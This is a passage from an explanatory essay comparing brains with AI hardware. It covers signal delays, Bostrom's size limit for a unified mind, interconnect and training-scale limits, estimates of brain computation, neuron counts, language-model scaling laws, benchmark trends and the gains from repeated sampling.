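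Few axons in the brain are that thick. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014) used an electron microscope to measure insulated axons that connect distant parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in three human brains. The thickest was 9 micrometres across, but the average was below 1 micrometre in all samples except one. A 1-micrometre axon should conduct at about 5 metres a second, so a signal would take 30 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of the longest of these connections. Axons without insulation are slower still, but they could not be measured because the tissue had decayed too much.

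Doubling a fibre's diameter doubles the speed of its signals but quadruples its volume. The extra bulk pushes parts of the brain further apart, which lengthens the fibres and cancels some of the gain. Liewald and colleagues cite a calculation that giving a human brain the short delays of a small animal's brain would make it impossibly large. Thick fibres also use much more energy, even when they carry no signals, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*.

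Large brains get around this by making only a few fibres thick. *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) compared mammals from shrews to whales and found that the fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds whatever the size of the brain. Wiring still takes up a larger share of the space in larger brains. White matter, the tissue that contains the long fibres, makes up 6% of the volume of the cortex in hedgehogs and more than 40% in humans. *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Zhang and Sejnowski) found that white matter grows as roughly the 4/3 power of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local circuits. If the grey matter doubles, the white matter becomes about two and a half times as large. Separating the two tissues may also save time. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*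 argues that long fibres running through the local circuits would lengthen the short connections there and slow them down.

Delay may also explain why the two halves of the brain do different jobs. Ringo and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, calculated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel between the left and right temporal lobes along a fibre of average thickness, so five round trips would take a quarter of a second, about half the time a person needs to recognise a face. They conjectured that the brain therefore gathers the neurons for each fast, detailed task on one side. If so, animals with very large brains, such as elephants and whales, should also have highly specialised hemispheres.

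Later evidence fits the conjecture without settling it. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compared primate brains across a 350-fold range of sizes. The larger ones had fewer long-range connections, longer paths between regions and more difference in wiring between left and right. These differences could have causes other than delay, and they don't establish that the brains function differently. Liewald and colleagues add that slow fibres may be useful. If signals reach a neuron after a range of delays, the neuron can respond to a pattern spread over time, such as the one that distinguishes the sound "b" from "p". Large brains evidently work very well with mostly slow fibres, so the evidence that delay shapes brain layout is much better than the evidence that it limits intelligence.

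### How large could a thinking machine be?

Bostrom uses signal speed to work out how large a mind could be while still acting as one unit. He requires that a signal can travel between any two elements and back in 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. At 120 metres a second, a signal covers 0.6 metres in 5 milliseconds, so the largest brain that meets the requirement is a sphere 0.6 metres across, with a volume of 0.113 cubic metres.

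For a machine, he takes signals to move at about 0.7 times the speed of light, a realistic figure for cables. In 5 milliseconds they cover about 1,050 kilometres, and a sphere of that diameter has a volume of 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres. This is the size of a dwarf planet, and about five billion billion times the volume of the largest brain. (The copy of the passage at AI Impacts has lost the units and run the exponent together with the number before it.)

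The calculation overestimates the limit for brains, because it assumes every fibre is as fast as the fastest nerves in the body. At 5 metres a second, the limit falls from 60 centimetres to 2.5 centimetres. Most long-range connections in a human brain therefore already miss Bostrom's target, and only the thickest fibres meet it.

Counting only the time a signal spends traveling makes communication between machines look faster than it is. A message also passes through switches, each of which has to read its address and send it on, and it may wait in a queue behind other messages. The last part of a long message arrives well after the first, by an amount that depends on the bandwidth of the link. Sending data over long distances also takes more energy than sending it across a chip, and a very large machine would need an enormous number of long links.

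### Links inside a real machine

The delays and data rates of actual hardware vary greatly with distance. The table's figures for delays within a building come from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) and describe hardware made before 2025. The data rates are for Nvidia's more recent Blackwell accelerators, except the lower figure for servers, which is for the previous generation.

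| Link | Delay | Data per second, per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its own memory | under 1 microsecond | 8 TB |
| Between accelerators in a server or rack | about 10 microseconds for an exchange among eight | 900 GB each way |
| Between servers in a building | 1 to 5 microseconds for one message | 50 to 100 GB each way |
| Between sites 1,000 km apart | 5 milliseconds for one message | depends on how much fibre the operator has |

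An exchange among eight neighbouring chips takes longer than a single message across the building because it involves several messages and each chip has to wait for all the others. Signal travel time hardly matters at these distances, since a signal crosses a 200-metre building in about 1 microsecond. Starting work on a chip can take longer than that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2020, needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small.

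These delays add up because the chips have to exchange results many times for each token. In the example system, each of the eight accelerators holds a slice of every layer. It multiplies its slice by the incoming numbers and gets only part of each sum, so the accelerators must add their partial results together before any can continue. Engineers call this step an all-reduce, and a layer usually needs two.

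Suppose the model has 60 layers and each exchange takes 5 to 10 microseconds. The 120 exchanges then add 0.6 to 1.2 milliseconds to each token, about as much as the 0.8 milliseconds needed to read the parameters. The maximum speed for one user falls from about 1,300 tokens a second to between 500 and 700.

More bandwidth would hardly speed up exchanges of data for a single token, because nearly all of the delay is latency. The list of numbers for one token might have 10,000 entries and take up 20 kilobytes, which the links inside a server can exchange in about 0.04 microseconds. When the system reads a prompt of 10,000 tokens, each exchange involves 10,000 times as much data and takes about 0.4 milliseconds, so most of the delay depends on bandwidth.

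Models too large for one server must also use the slower links between servers. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a server of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of how well chips and their software run AI coding agents. One solution is to put the first layers on one server and the later layers on another, so that each token crosses between them only once. But the second server can't start on a token until the first has finished with it. Speculative decoding would recover some of the lost time, but until recently a widely used serving program could not combine it with this arrangement, and the B200s ran Kimi K3 very slowly.

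Connecting more chips doesn't always make a system more efficient. For MiniMax M3, a smaller model, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary servers produced more tokens per dollar than a rack of 72 connected accelerators. Software for the rack was less well tuned, and the component that assigns requests to chips could become a bottleneck because its work grows with the number and length of the conversations. In another test, four accelerators each kept a separate part of the key-value cache. When a conversation returned to an accelerator that didn't hold its cache, that accelerator had to process the whole text again. The system could reuse only 29% of the text, although 96% of it was repeated from earlier requests. Bostrom's calculation leaves out these inefficiencies, which don't result from the speed of light.

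### Limits on training

Training a model takes far more hardware and communication than running it. The system passes a batch of text, typically millions of tokens, through the model. It then works backwards through the layers to compute gradients, which show how each parameter should change to improve the predictions. The system must use these gradients to update the parameters before it can start the next batch.

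Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways to divide this work:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text, and the groups average their gradients after every batch.
- Tensor parallelism cuts up each layer's parameters, as in the example system, and needs exchanges within every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips.
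- Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips.

The largest runs combine all four, but each further split leaves every chip with a smaller piece of work. Multiplying two *d* × *d* matrices takes *d*³ multiplications, while the chip moves only about 3*d*² numbers in and out. Halving *d* therefore halves the arithmetic done for each number moved. On an H100, *d* has to be at least about 900 to keep the arithmetic units from sitting idle while data is moved.

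*Data movement limits to frontier model training* estimates that, for three-month training runs on H100s, chip utilisation begins to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. This is roughly a hundred times the compute of the largest run in 2024. Training compute was then growing just over fourfold a year, and at that rate runs would reach this size in about three years. Companies can still train larger models beyond this point by buying more chips, but each chip does less useful work.

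The time each step takes also limits how large a model can be trained in three months, however many chips are used. The calculation assumes that a model with *N* parameters trains on 20*N* tokens, in batches of 4 million, and has 100 blocks, each with two multiplications in sequence. Each batch passes through the blocks forwards and backwards, which takes 400 sequential steps. If computing and communication take at least 9 microseconds per step, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion batches fit into three months. Under these assumptions, the largest model that could be trained in time has slightly over 400 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

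Better links would raise both limits, especially if delay and bandwidth improve together. If all delays were cut tenfold, utilisation would fall at 10^29 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Connecting every chip in the building at the speed of the links inside a server would raise that threshold to 4 × 10^29. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10^31, because when only one improves, the other soon becomes the bottleneck.

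These figures depend heavily on how large the batches can be. Larger batches mean fewer sequential steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text barely improves the gradients. The baseline assumes that the useful batch size grows slowly as models improve. If it grows at the faster rate that the AI company DeepSeek reported, utilisation holds up until 3 × 10^33 FLOP, more than a hundred thousand times the baseline limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic, but nobody has measured the rate well. Because the estimated limit can move by five orders of magnitude, it is a poor basis for predicting when progress will stop. Money may run out first, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

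One reason to spread training over several sites is that a single location may not have enough electricity for all the chips. Data parallelism suits long distances best, because the copies of the model need to communicate only once per batch, so a few milliseconds of delay matter little. The amount of data is a harder problem. Gradients for a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 2 TB, so a link carrying 1 TB a second between two sites would take two seconds to send them for every batch, possibly as long as the computation itself.

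The sites can avoid most of this traffic by exchanging results less often. Each trains its own copy of the model for several hundred batches before they combine their changes. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this method, called DiLoCo, with eight groups of machines and models of up to 400 million parameters. They matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In 2025 Zachary Charles and colleagues extended the comparison to models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that, with careful tuning, the method did better relative to ordinary training as models grew. This is encouraging, but the example system's model is 100 times larger than the largest they tested.

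### One large mind or many

There is a trade-off between a mind's size and its speed, which Sandberg examined in a 1999 paper on hypothetical planet-sized computers. Bostrom's limit of 10 milliseconds makes sense for neurons, which can fire about twice in that time, but a 2 GHz chip completes 20 million cycles in the same period. If a signal had to make a round trip in two clock cycles, the machine could be no more than about 10 centimetres across, smaller than a brain. A mind that used its faster elements fully and stayed as closely connected as a brain would therefore have to be small.

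Language models can work with longer signal delays because the relevant step is a layer rather than a clock cycle. The example system takes about 13 microseconds to read the parameters of one layer, and a signal could travel almost 3 kilometres in that time. Such a system could therefore fill a large building before signal travel time became its main problem.

If the model ran on a machine the size of a dwarf planet and each of its 120 exchanges per token had to cross the full 1,050 kilometres, a token would take at least 0.6 seconds, and the model would write more slowly than a person speaks. Putting half of the layers on each side of the machine would reduce the crossings to two per token, one out and one back. The model could then produce at most 100 tokens a second, and each side would be idle while the other worked, unless it had other texts to process.

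Its owner would do better to run a separate model on each side and let them exchange messages. But the system would then be a group of minds. Each can write several tokens before anything arrives from the other side, so each works from different information and draws conclusions the other hasn't yet received. Faster thinking increases this separation. For minds running at a thousand times human speed, a 10-millisecond round trip would feel like ten seconds, and a question to the opposite side of the Earth would seem to take over three minutes to answer.

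There is no sharp boundary between one mind and many. If Ringo and colleagues are right, the human hemispheres divide some of their work because signals cross slowly between them. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by counting a superintelligence as a single system even if it consists of millions of copies. They imagine that such copies might share knowledge constantly, or that varied specialists might organise themselves through something like a market. The distinction still matters because a group gains most on tasks it can divide. Bostrom's calculation is best read as showing how large a well-coordinated group of machines could be, not as evidence that a single fast mind could be as large as a dwarf planet.

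### Communication between minds

People exchange information far more slowly than computers do. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) cites an estimate that a person can convey at most 60 bits a second by talking, or take in at most that much by reading. An ordinary computer link carries a billion bits a second, about 17 million times as much.

Digital minds don't automatically benefit from this. Most AI agents communicate in text, and a model that writes 50 tokens a second from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 830 bits a second. This is only about 14 times Lawrence's figure for people, though the receiving model can read the text far faster than it was written.

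Digital systems' advantage in communication is largest when copies of the same model share what they have learned directly. In data-parallel training, each copy reads different text, and averaging their gradients lets every copy learn from all of it. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, one exchange is 16 trillion bits, which takes 20 seconds over a link of 100 GB a second and would take more than 8,000 years at the speed of human speech. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has cited this kind of sharing as a main reason to think that digital intelligence may surpass ours. A human teacher can't copy her synaptic strengths into a student, and they would be useless there anyway, because no two brains have the same wiring.

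Counting bits overstates the gain from sharing gradients, since much of a gradient is noise and a well-chosen sentence can be very useful. Sharing also works only between nearly identical copies, because a correction to one model's parameters can't be applied to a model with a different design. Bostrom similarly argues that minds can swap memories easily only if they store them in a common format. He doesn't expect the first brain emulations to be able to do this. Copies can instead share recordings of what they saw and did, but Genewein and colleagues warn that observing someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. A recording may not contain everything that led to a choice, and it doesn't show what would have happened after a different choice.

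Lawrence thinks slow human communication has an advantage. He compares minds by their "embodiment factor", the ratio of computing power to communication speed. He assumes that a person performs 10^18 operations a second and communicates 100 bits a second, which gives a factor of 10^16. A 2017 desktop computer, with 10^10 operations and a billion bits a second, has a factor of 10. People can therefore share only a tiny part of what they think. He likens them to racing cars with powerful engines and tyres as thin as a bicycle's, which can use their power only with extraordinary control.

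As a result, Lawrence argues, people have to build detailed models of one another and choose carefully what to communicate. He illustrates this with a scene a playwright described to him. A man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence. He knows that her mother has been seriously ill, and without a word he goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she realises that he knows what has happened. The sound carries almost no information, but she understands a great deal from it because each has a good model of the other. Lawrence therefore doubts that machines with much faster links would learn to abstract as people do.

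The ratio for humans is uncertain. Lawrence estimates that a full simulation of the brain would require 10^18 operations a second, but the Open Philanthropy range mentioned earlier, 10^13 to 10^17, would lower the ratio to between 10^11 and 10^15. The ratio for machines has risen. An accelerator that performs 10^15 operations a second and has a link of 100 GB a second has a ratio of over 1,000. The human ratio is still higher by at least eight orders of magnitude.

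The argument's weaker step is from bandwidth to abstraction. Genewein and colleagues reply that models pick up abstractions from human writing, but this answers only part of the argument, because copying existing abstractions is easier than forming new ones. However, limited memory may put a machine under some of the same pressure to abstract that limited speech puts on people. At 20 tokens per parameter, the example model would train on 20 trillion tokens, or about 80 TB of text, while its parameters take up 1 TB. It can't store the text word for word, so it has to find patterns that make the text shorter to describe.

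## Number of computing elements

Bostrom's comparison gives no figure for the number of elements in a machine. Recent figures for both brains and machines are easy to find, but they are counts of different things.

| Element | Number |
|---|---|
| Neurons in a human brain | about 86 billion, 16 billion of them in the cortex |
| Synapses in a human brain | 10^14 to 10^15 (100 to 1,000 trillion) |
| Transistors on one Nvidia accelerator | 208 billion (Blackwell) or 336 billion (Rubin, 2026) |
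| Parameters in Kimi K3, a large open model | 2.8 trillion |
| Chips in the largest known data centre | equivalent to 1.5 million H100s |

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, who examined the brains of only four men in 2009. They dissolved the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained, stirred the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and counted those of neurons in small samples. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared several studies and concluded that the number could be from 61 to 99 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death.

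Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the data-centre figure, which is for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. The figure measures computing power in H100 equivalents, so a chip newer than the H100 counts as more than one. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 1.5 million H100s would have about 10^17 transistors, at least a hundred times the number of synapses in a brain.

The ratio of transistors to synapses means little, because a transistor does much less than a synapse. Multiplying two numbers often takes thousands of transistors. A synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it to passing signals, while a model parameter has no effect until an arithmetic unit reads it. Neurons are more complicated still. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate how a single cortical neuron responds to its inputs.

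People often compare parameters with synapses, since learning changes both. Kimi K3 has between 36 and 360 times fewer parameters than a human brain has synapses. But a chip uses the same arithmetic units for billions of parameters in turn, whereas each synapse handles only its own signals, perhaps once a second. A few fast elements can do the work of many slow ones, so a fair comparison has to combine number with speed, usually as operations per second.

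### How much computing does a brain do?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the Open Philanthropy study cited earlier, describes four ways to estimate this:

- Count the signals between neurons and estimate how many operations it takes to reproduce each one.
- Take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up to the whole.
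- Divide the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit. The result is an upper limit of about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second.
- Estimate how much data moves around the brain, and assume the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as in computers. AI Impacts obtained 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations a second this way.

Most authors count signals. Carlsmith begins with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and assumes that a signal reaches each one 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Many recordings show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons. Energy use also points to a low average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.

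In the simplest model, each signal needs one operation, an addition that raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the strength of the synapse. The total is then 10^13 to 10^15 operations a second. Allowing 100 operations per signal, to cover both the rise and fall of its effect and the processing inside the neuron, raises the upper end to 10^17.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain's non-neuronal cells would add much. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match the brain, and sees less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.

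In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that the retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. Moravec multiplied this by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and got 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. Scaling by number of neurons instead would give 10^12, because by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Carlsmith is also unsure that the retina only detects edges and motion, and some recent models of its neurons point to higher numbers.

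*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also counted signals, but got about 10^17. Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and 100 signals a second at each synapse, with 5 bits per signal. By Lennie's estimate, even 13 spikes a second would take more energy than the entire body uses. At one signal a second, Bostrom's method gives about 10^15. He regarded 10^17 as close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often fire together so that their signal can be distinguished from noise, and a program might replace a whole group with something simpler.

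An emulation has to copy the brain's mechanisms as well as match its abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, from the Future of Humanity Institute, estimates the computing needed at different levels of detail. A model of neurons and synapses needs 10^18 operations a second, a model of the electrical state of every small stretch of each neuron needs 10^22, and a model that adds the cell's chemistry needs 10^25. Tracking individual molecules would take 10^43. The 10^18 figure seems to contain a slip, which Carlsmith noticed, because the listed assumptions of 10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 updates a second multiply to 10^19. The 10^19 figure is far above Carlsmith's figures mainly because the emulation updates every connection a thousand times a second, even when no signal is passing.

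The table compares these estimates with current hardware, using assumed speeds of 2 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second for a Blackwell accelerator and 1.5 × 10^21 for Colossus 2.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Main assumption | Accelerators per brain | Brains on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | The whole brain is as efficient as the retina, per unit of volume | 1/20 | 15 million |
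| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | Neurons fire at most about once a second | 1/2 | 1.5 million |
| Bostrom, upper limit | 10^17 | Neurons fire 100 times a second | 50 | 15,000 |
| Emulation, neurons and synapses | 10^18 | Every synapse needs constant updating | 500 | 1,500 |
| Emulation, electrical detail | 10^22 | The state of each stretch of a neuron matters | 5 million | less than one |
| Emulation, with cell chemistry | 10^25 | The chemistry matters too | 5 billion | less than one |

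Published estimates span an even wider range, from 10^12 to 10^28 (AI Impacts, 2015). Much of this disagreement is about how closely a machine has to copy the brain. The table's estimates for matching only what the brain can do differ by a factor of a thousand, and Bostrom's estimate would be considerably lower with a realistic firing rate. If these estimates are about right, one accelerator already does as much arithmetic as a brain, to within a factor of 50.

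A single accelerator could not hold a brain's worth of connections. At one byte per synapse, these would fill 100 to 1,000 TB, the memory of roughly 500 to 5,000 accelerators. Carlsmith warns that his method finds an amount of computing power that is enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares it to counting the bricks in a bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few would do. The biology is also uncertain. Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

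Current language models use comparatively little arithmetic. The example system needs 100 billion operations per token, so at 50 tokens a second it performs 5 × 10^12 operations a second for each text, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Either the range is too high for the work these models do, or the models lack abilities that require more computation. Both may be true, since a model can write a competent legal memo but doesn't control a body.

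### What more neurons do for animals

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. The largest meta-analysis, by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2022), combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. A person whose brain is a tenth larger than average, roughly one standard deviation, would on average score 3 or 4 points higher. Brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Earlier analyses found stronger correlations, such as the 0.33 in the 2005 paper that Sotala cites, but Pietschnig and colleagues found that selective publication had probably inflated those results.

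Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) avoided much of that problem by announcing their analysis in advance. They found a small correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test scores in over 13,000 British adults. The effect is probably real, and family background doesn't seem to explain it, because James Lee and colleagues (2019) found that within families, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher.

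Volume is only a rough guide to the number of elements. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, cites three studies in which some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. Nobody can count the neurons of a living person, so nobody has tested whether people with more neurons score higher on intelligence tests. In fish, neuron number and performance do rise together. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (2019) reported that guppies bred for large brains had more neurons than those bred for small brains. Earlier experiments had shown that the large-brained guppies also did better on some learning tasks.

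Volume is a worse guide across species, because some animals pack their neurons much more tightly than others. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017) found more cortical neurons in a golden retriever than in a brown bear, whose cortex is about three times as large. Hoofed animals such as giraffes have a large, highly folded cortex with relatively few neurons, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014). Birds pack neurons very tightly. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, less than a third as much as a capuchin monkey's, but the region that corresponds to the cortex has over a billion neurons, about as many as the monkey's cortex.

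Counting neurons instead of measuring brain volume does not explain why people are more intelligent than elephants, which have about three times as many neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion in an African elephant. Almost 98% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number, which is consistent with the theory that intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons.

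Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, about twice as many as a person. They counted cells in thin slices of tissue instead of dissolving it. Herculano-Houzel has argued that whales should have far fewer neurons, as their hoofed relatives do. If the high count is right, cortical neurons alone don't produce human abilities, though they may still be necessary. Whales may also be cleverer than anyone has shown, since animals that live at sea and have no hands are difficult to test.

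### Scaling laws for language models

Researchers can vary the size of an artificial network while keeping its design the same, a cleaner comparison than evolution provides. They usually measure the result by the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.53 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 12.6 equally likely tokens.

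In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell smoothly, along what mathematicians call a power law, as models, data and computing grew. They advised spending most of any extra computing on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training text should instead grow at about the same rate, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the company's earlier Gopher, but trained on more than four times as much text. It did better for about the same computing. They described the loss with this formula:

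*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the extra loss from having too little data. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants didn't match the data well, and refitted them as *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, α = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

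With these constants, and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives the losses below. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.96 | 7.1 |
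| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.88 | 6.5 |

Each row takes a hundred times as much computing as the one before and lowers the loss by less than half as much as the previous step did. Adding parameters without more training data helps less. Increasing the 100-billion-parameter model to a trillion parameters, while still training it on 2 trillion tokens, would lower its loss only from 1.96 to 1.92, and infinitely many parameters would bring it to 1.88. The bottom rows lie well beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for their fit, so the exact values are uncertain.

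A small fall in loss can still matter a great deal. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a model that has learned to follow a proof may improve only on the few tokens at key steps in the argument. The formula therefore describes how prediction improves, but researchers have to use tests to find out which abilities appear.

### Model size, training and test scores since 2025

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Meta's three Llama 3.1 models are a good test of the effect of size, because they share a design and were trained on similar amounts of text, about 15 trillion tokens. The model with 8 billion parameters scores 115.5, the one with 70 billion 125.1, and the one with 405 billion 127.7. The score rises by about 3 points per doubling of size between the first two models, and by about 1 point per doubling between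 the last two. The scores have wide error margins, which overlap heavily for the two larger models, but the pattern agrees with the formula.

Training on more text can make up for having fewer parameters. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and scores 114.6, about the same as the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 68 times fewer parameters but trained on about 19 times as much text. The Llama model also needed less than a third of the computing to train. Companies now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since a smaller model is cheaper to run.

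In early 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. It scores 137, seven points more than GPT-4o, so a larger model still helped. But o1 had reached 142 two months earlier, and the small, cheap o3-mini reached 141. Both are reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of steps before answering. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Scores rose similarly in models whose number of parameters stayed the same. Kimi K2 scores 140 and its reasoning version 145, and an Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters went from 139 to 145.

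Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning and found that scores rose along an S-shaped curve before levelling off at a ceiling. The training method affected both the ceiling and how fast a model approached it. Larger models had higher ceilings, and one overtook a smaller model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Toby Ord (2025) estimated from OpenAI's published charts that achieving the same gain as a 100-fold increase in compute for answering takes about a 10,000-fold increase in compute for reinforcement learning. The charts have no numbers on their axes, so they are weak evidence for a general rule, but such a steep increase is consistent with the S-shaped curve.

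Between September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and November 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year. Models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this growth alone had produced the 14-point yearly gain, each tenfold increase in computing would have raised the score by about 20 points.

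Better algorithms must account for part of the 14-point gain. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year. Combined with fivefold growth in hardware use, that is equivalent to having 15 to 30 times as much computing each year. A tenfold increase in this combined measure is then worth about 10 to 12 points, roughly half the figure for hardware alone. The calculation is rough, and the 14 points cannot be divided neatly between hardware and algorithms, because much of the progress in algorithms is useful only at large scale and researchers need computing to find it.

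According to Genewein and colleagues, exponential growth in computing gives only linear progress if each equal step in ability needs a fixed multiple of computing, but exponential progress if ability grows in proportion to computing. The index looks like the first case, but its points are an arbitrary unit. On METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, the same models have improved exponentially. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure shows what an extra point or an extra hour of task length is worth.

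### More copies and more attempts

More hardware can also run more copies of the same model. If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of B200s, each equal to about two and a half H100s, it would have 600,000 chips. At the 3 to 16 users per chip that SemiAnalysis' figures imply, it could generate between 2 million and 10 million texts at once, each at about 15 times human reading speed.

The simplest use of many copies is to give them all the same problem. Because the model picks tokens partly at random, the attempts differ. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, this chance is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. Extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

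Bradley Brown and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). An open coding model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. In many of their experiments, the share of problems solved rose steadily with each tenfold increase in attempts. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explained why the gains come so slowly, even though the formula predicts fast success on any one problem. A set of problems usually includes some that the model solves only once in thousands of attempts, and these remain after it has solved the easy ones.

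These results count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so somebody still has to find the right one. Automatic tests can often do this for software, but it is much harder in mathematics without an answer key. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from around 80% to over 95%. But the most common answer was right only about 40% of the time, and the extra attempts hardly changed that.

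Voting works only if the model's most common answer is the right one. If a model answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 copies will be right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that accuracy on a mixed set of questions can rise and then fall as votes are added, because accuracy on the easy questions levels off while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling.

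A better model can outscore a weaker one that is allowed far more attempts. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It scored 213 points with the official limit of 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000, just enough for a gold medal. The later o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem. Both systems generated many candidate programs before choosing which to submit, so o3 also relied on repeated attempts.

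Reinforcement learning may improve a model partly by making it more likely to give good answers that it could already produce. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models often solved more problems. Training had made good answers more frequent but narrowed the variety of approaches. The study tested fairly small open models, so the finding may not hold for the much longer training that the leading companies now use.

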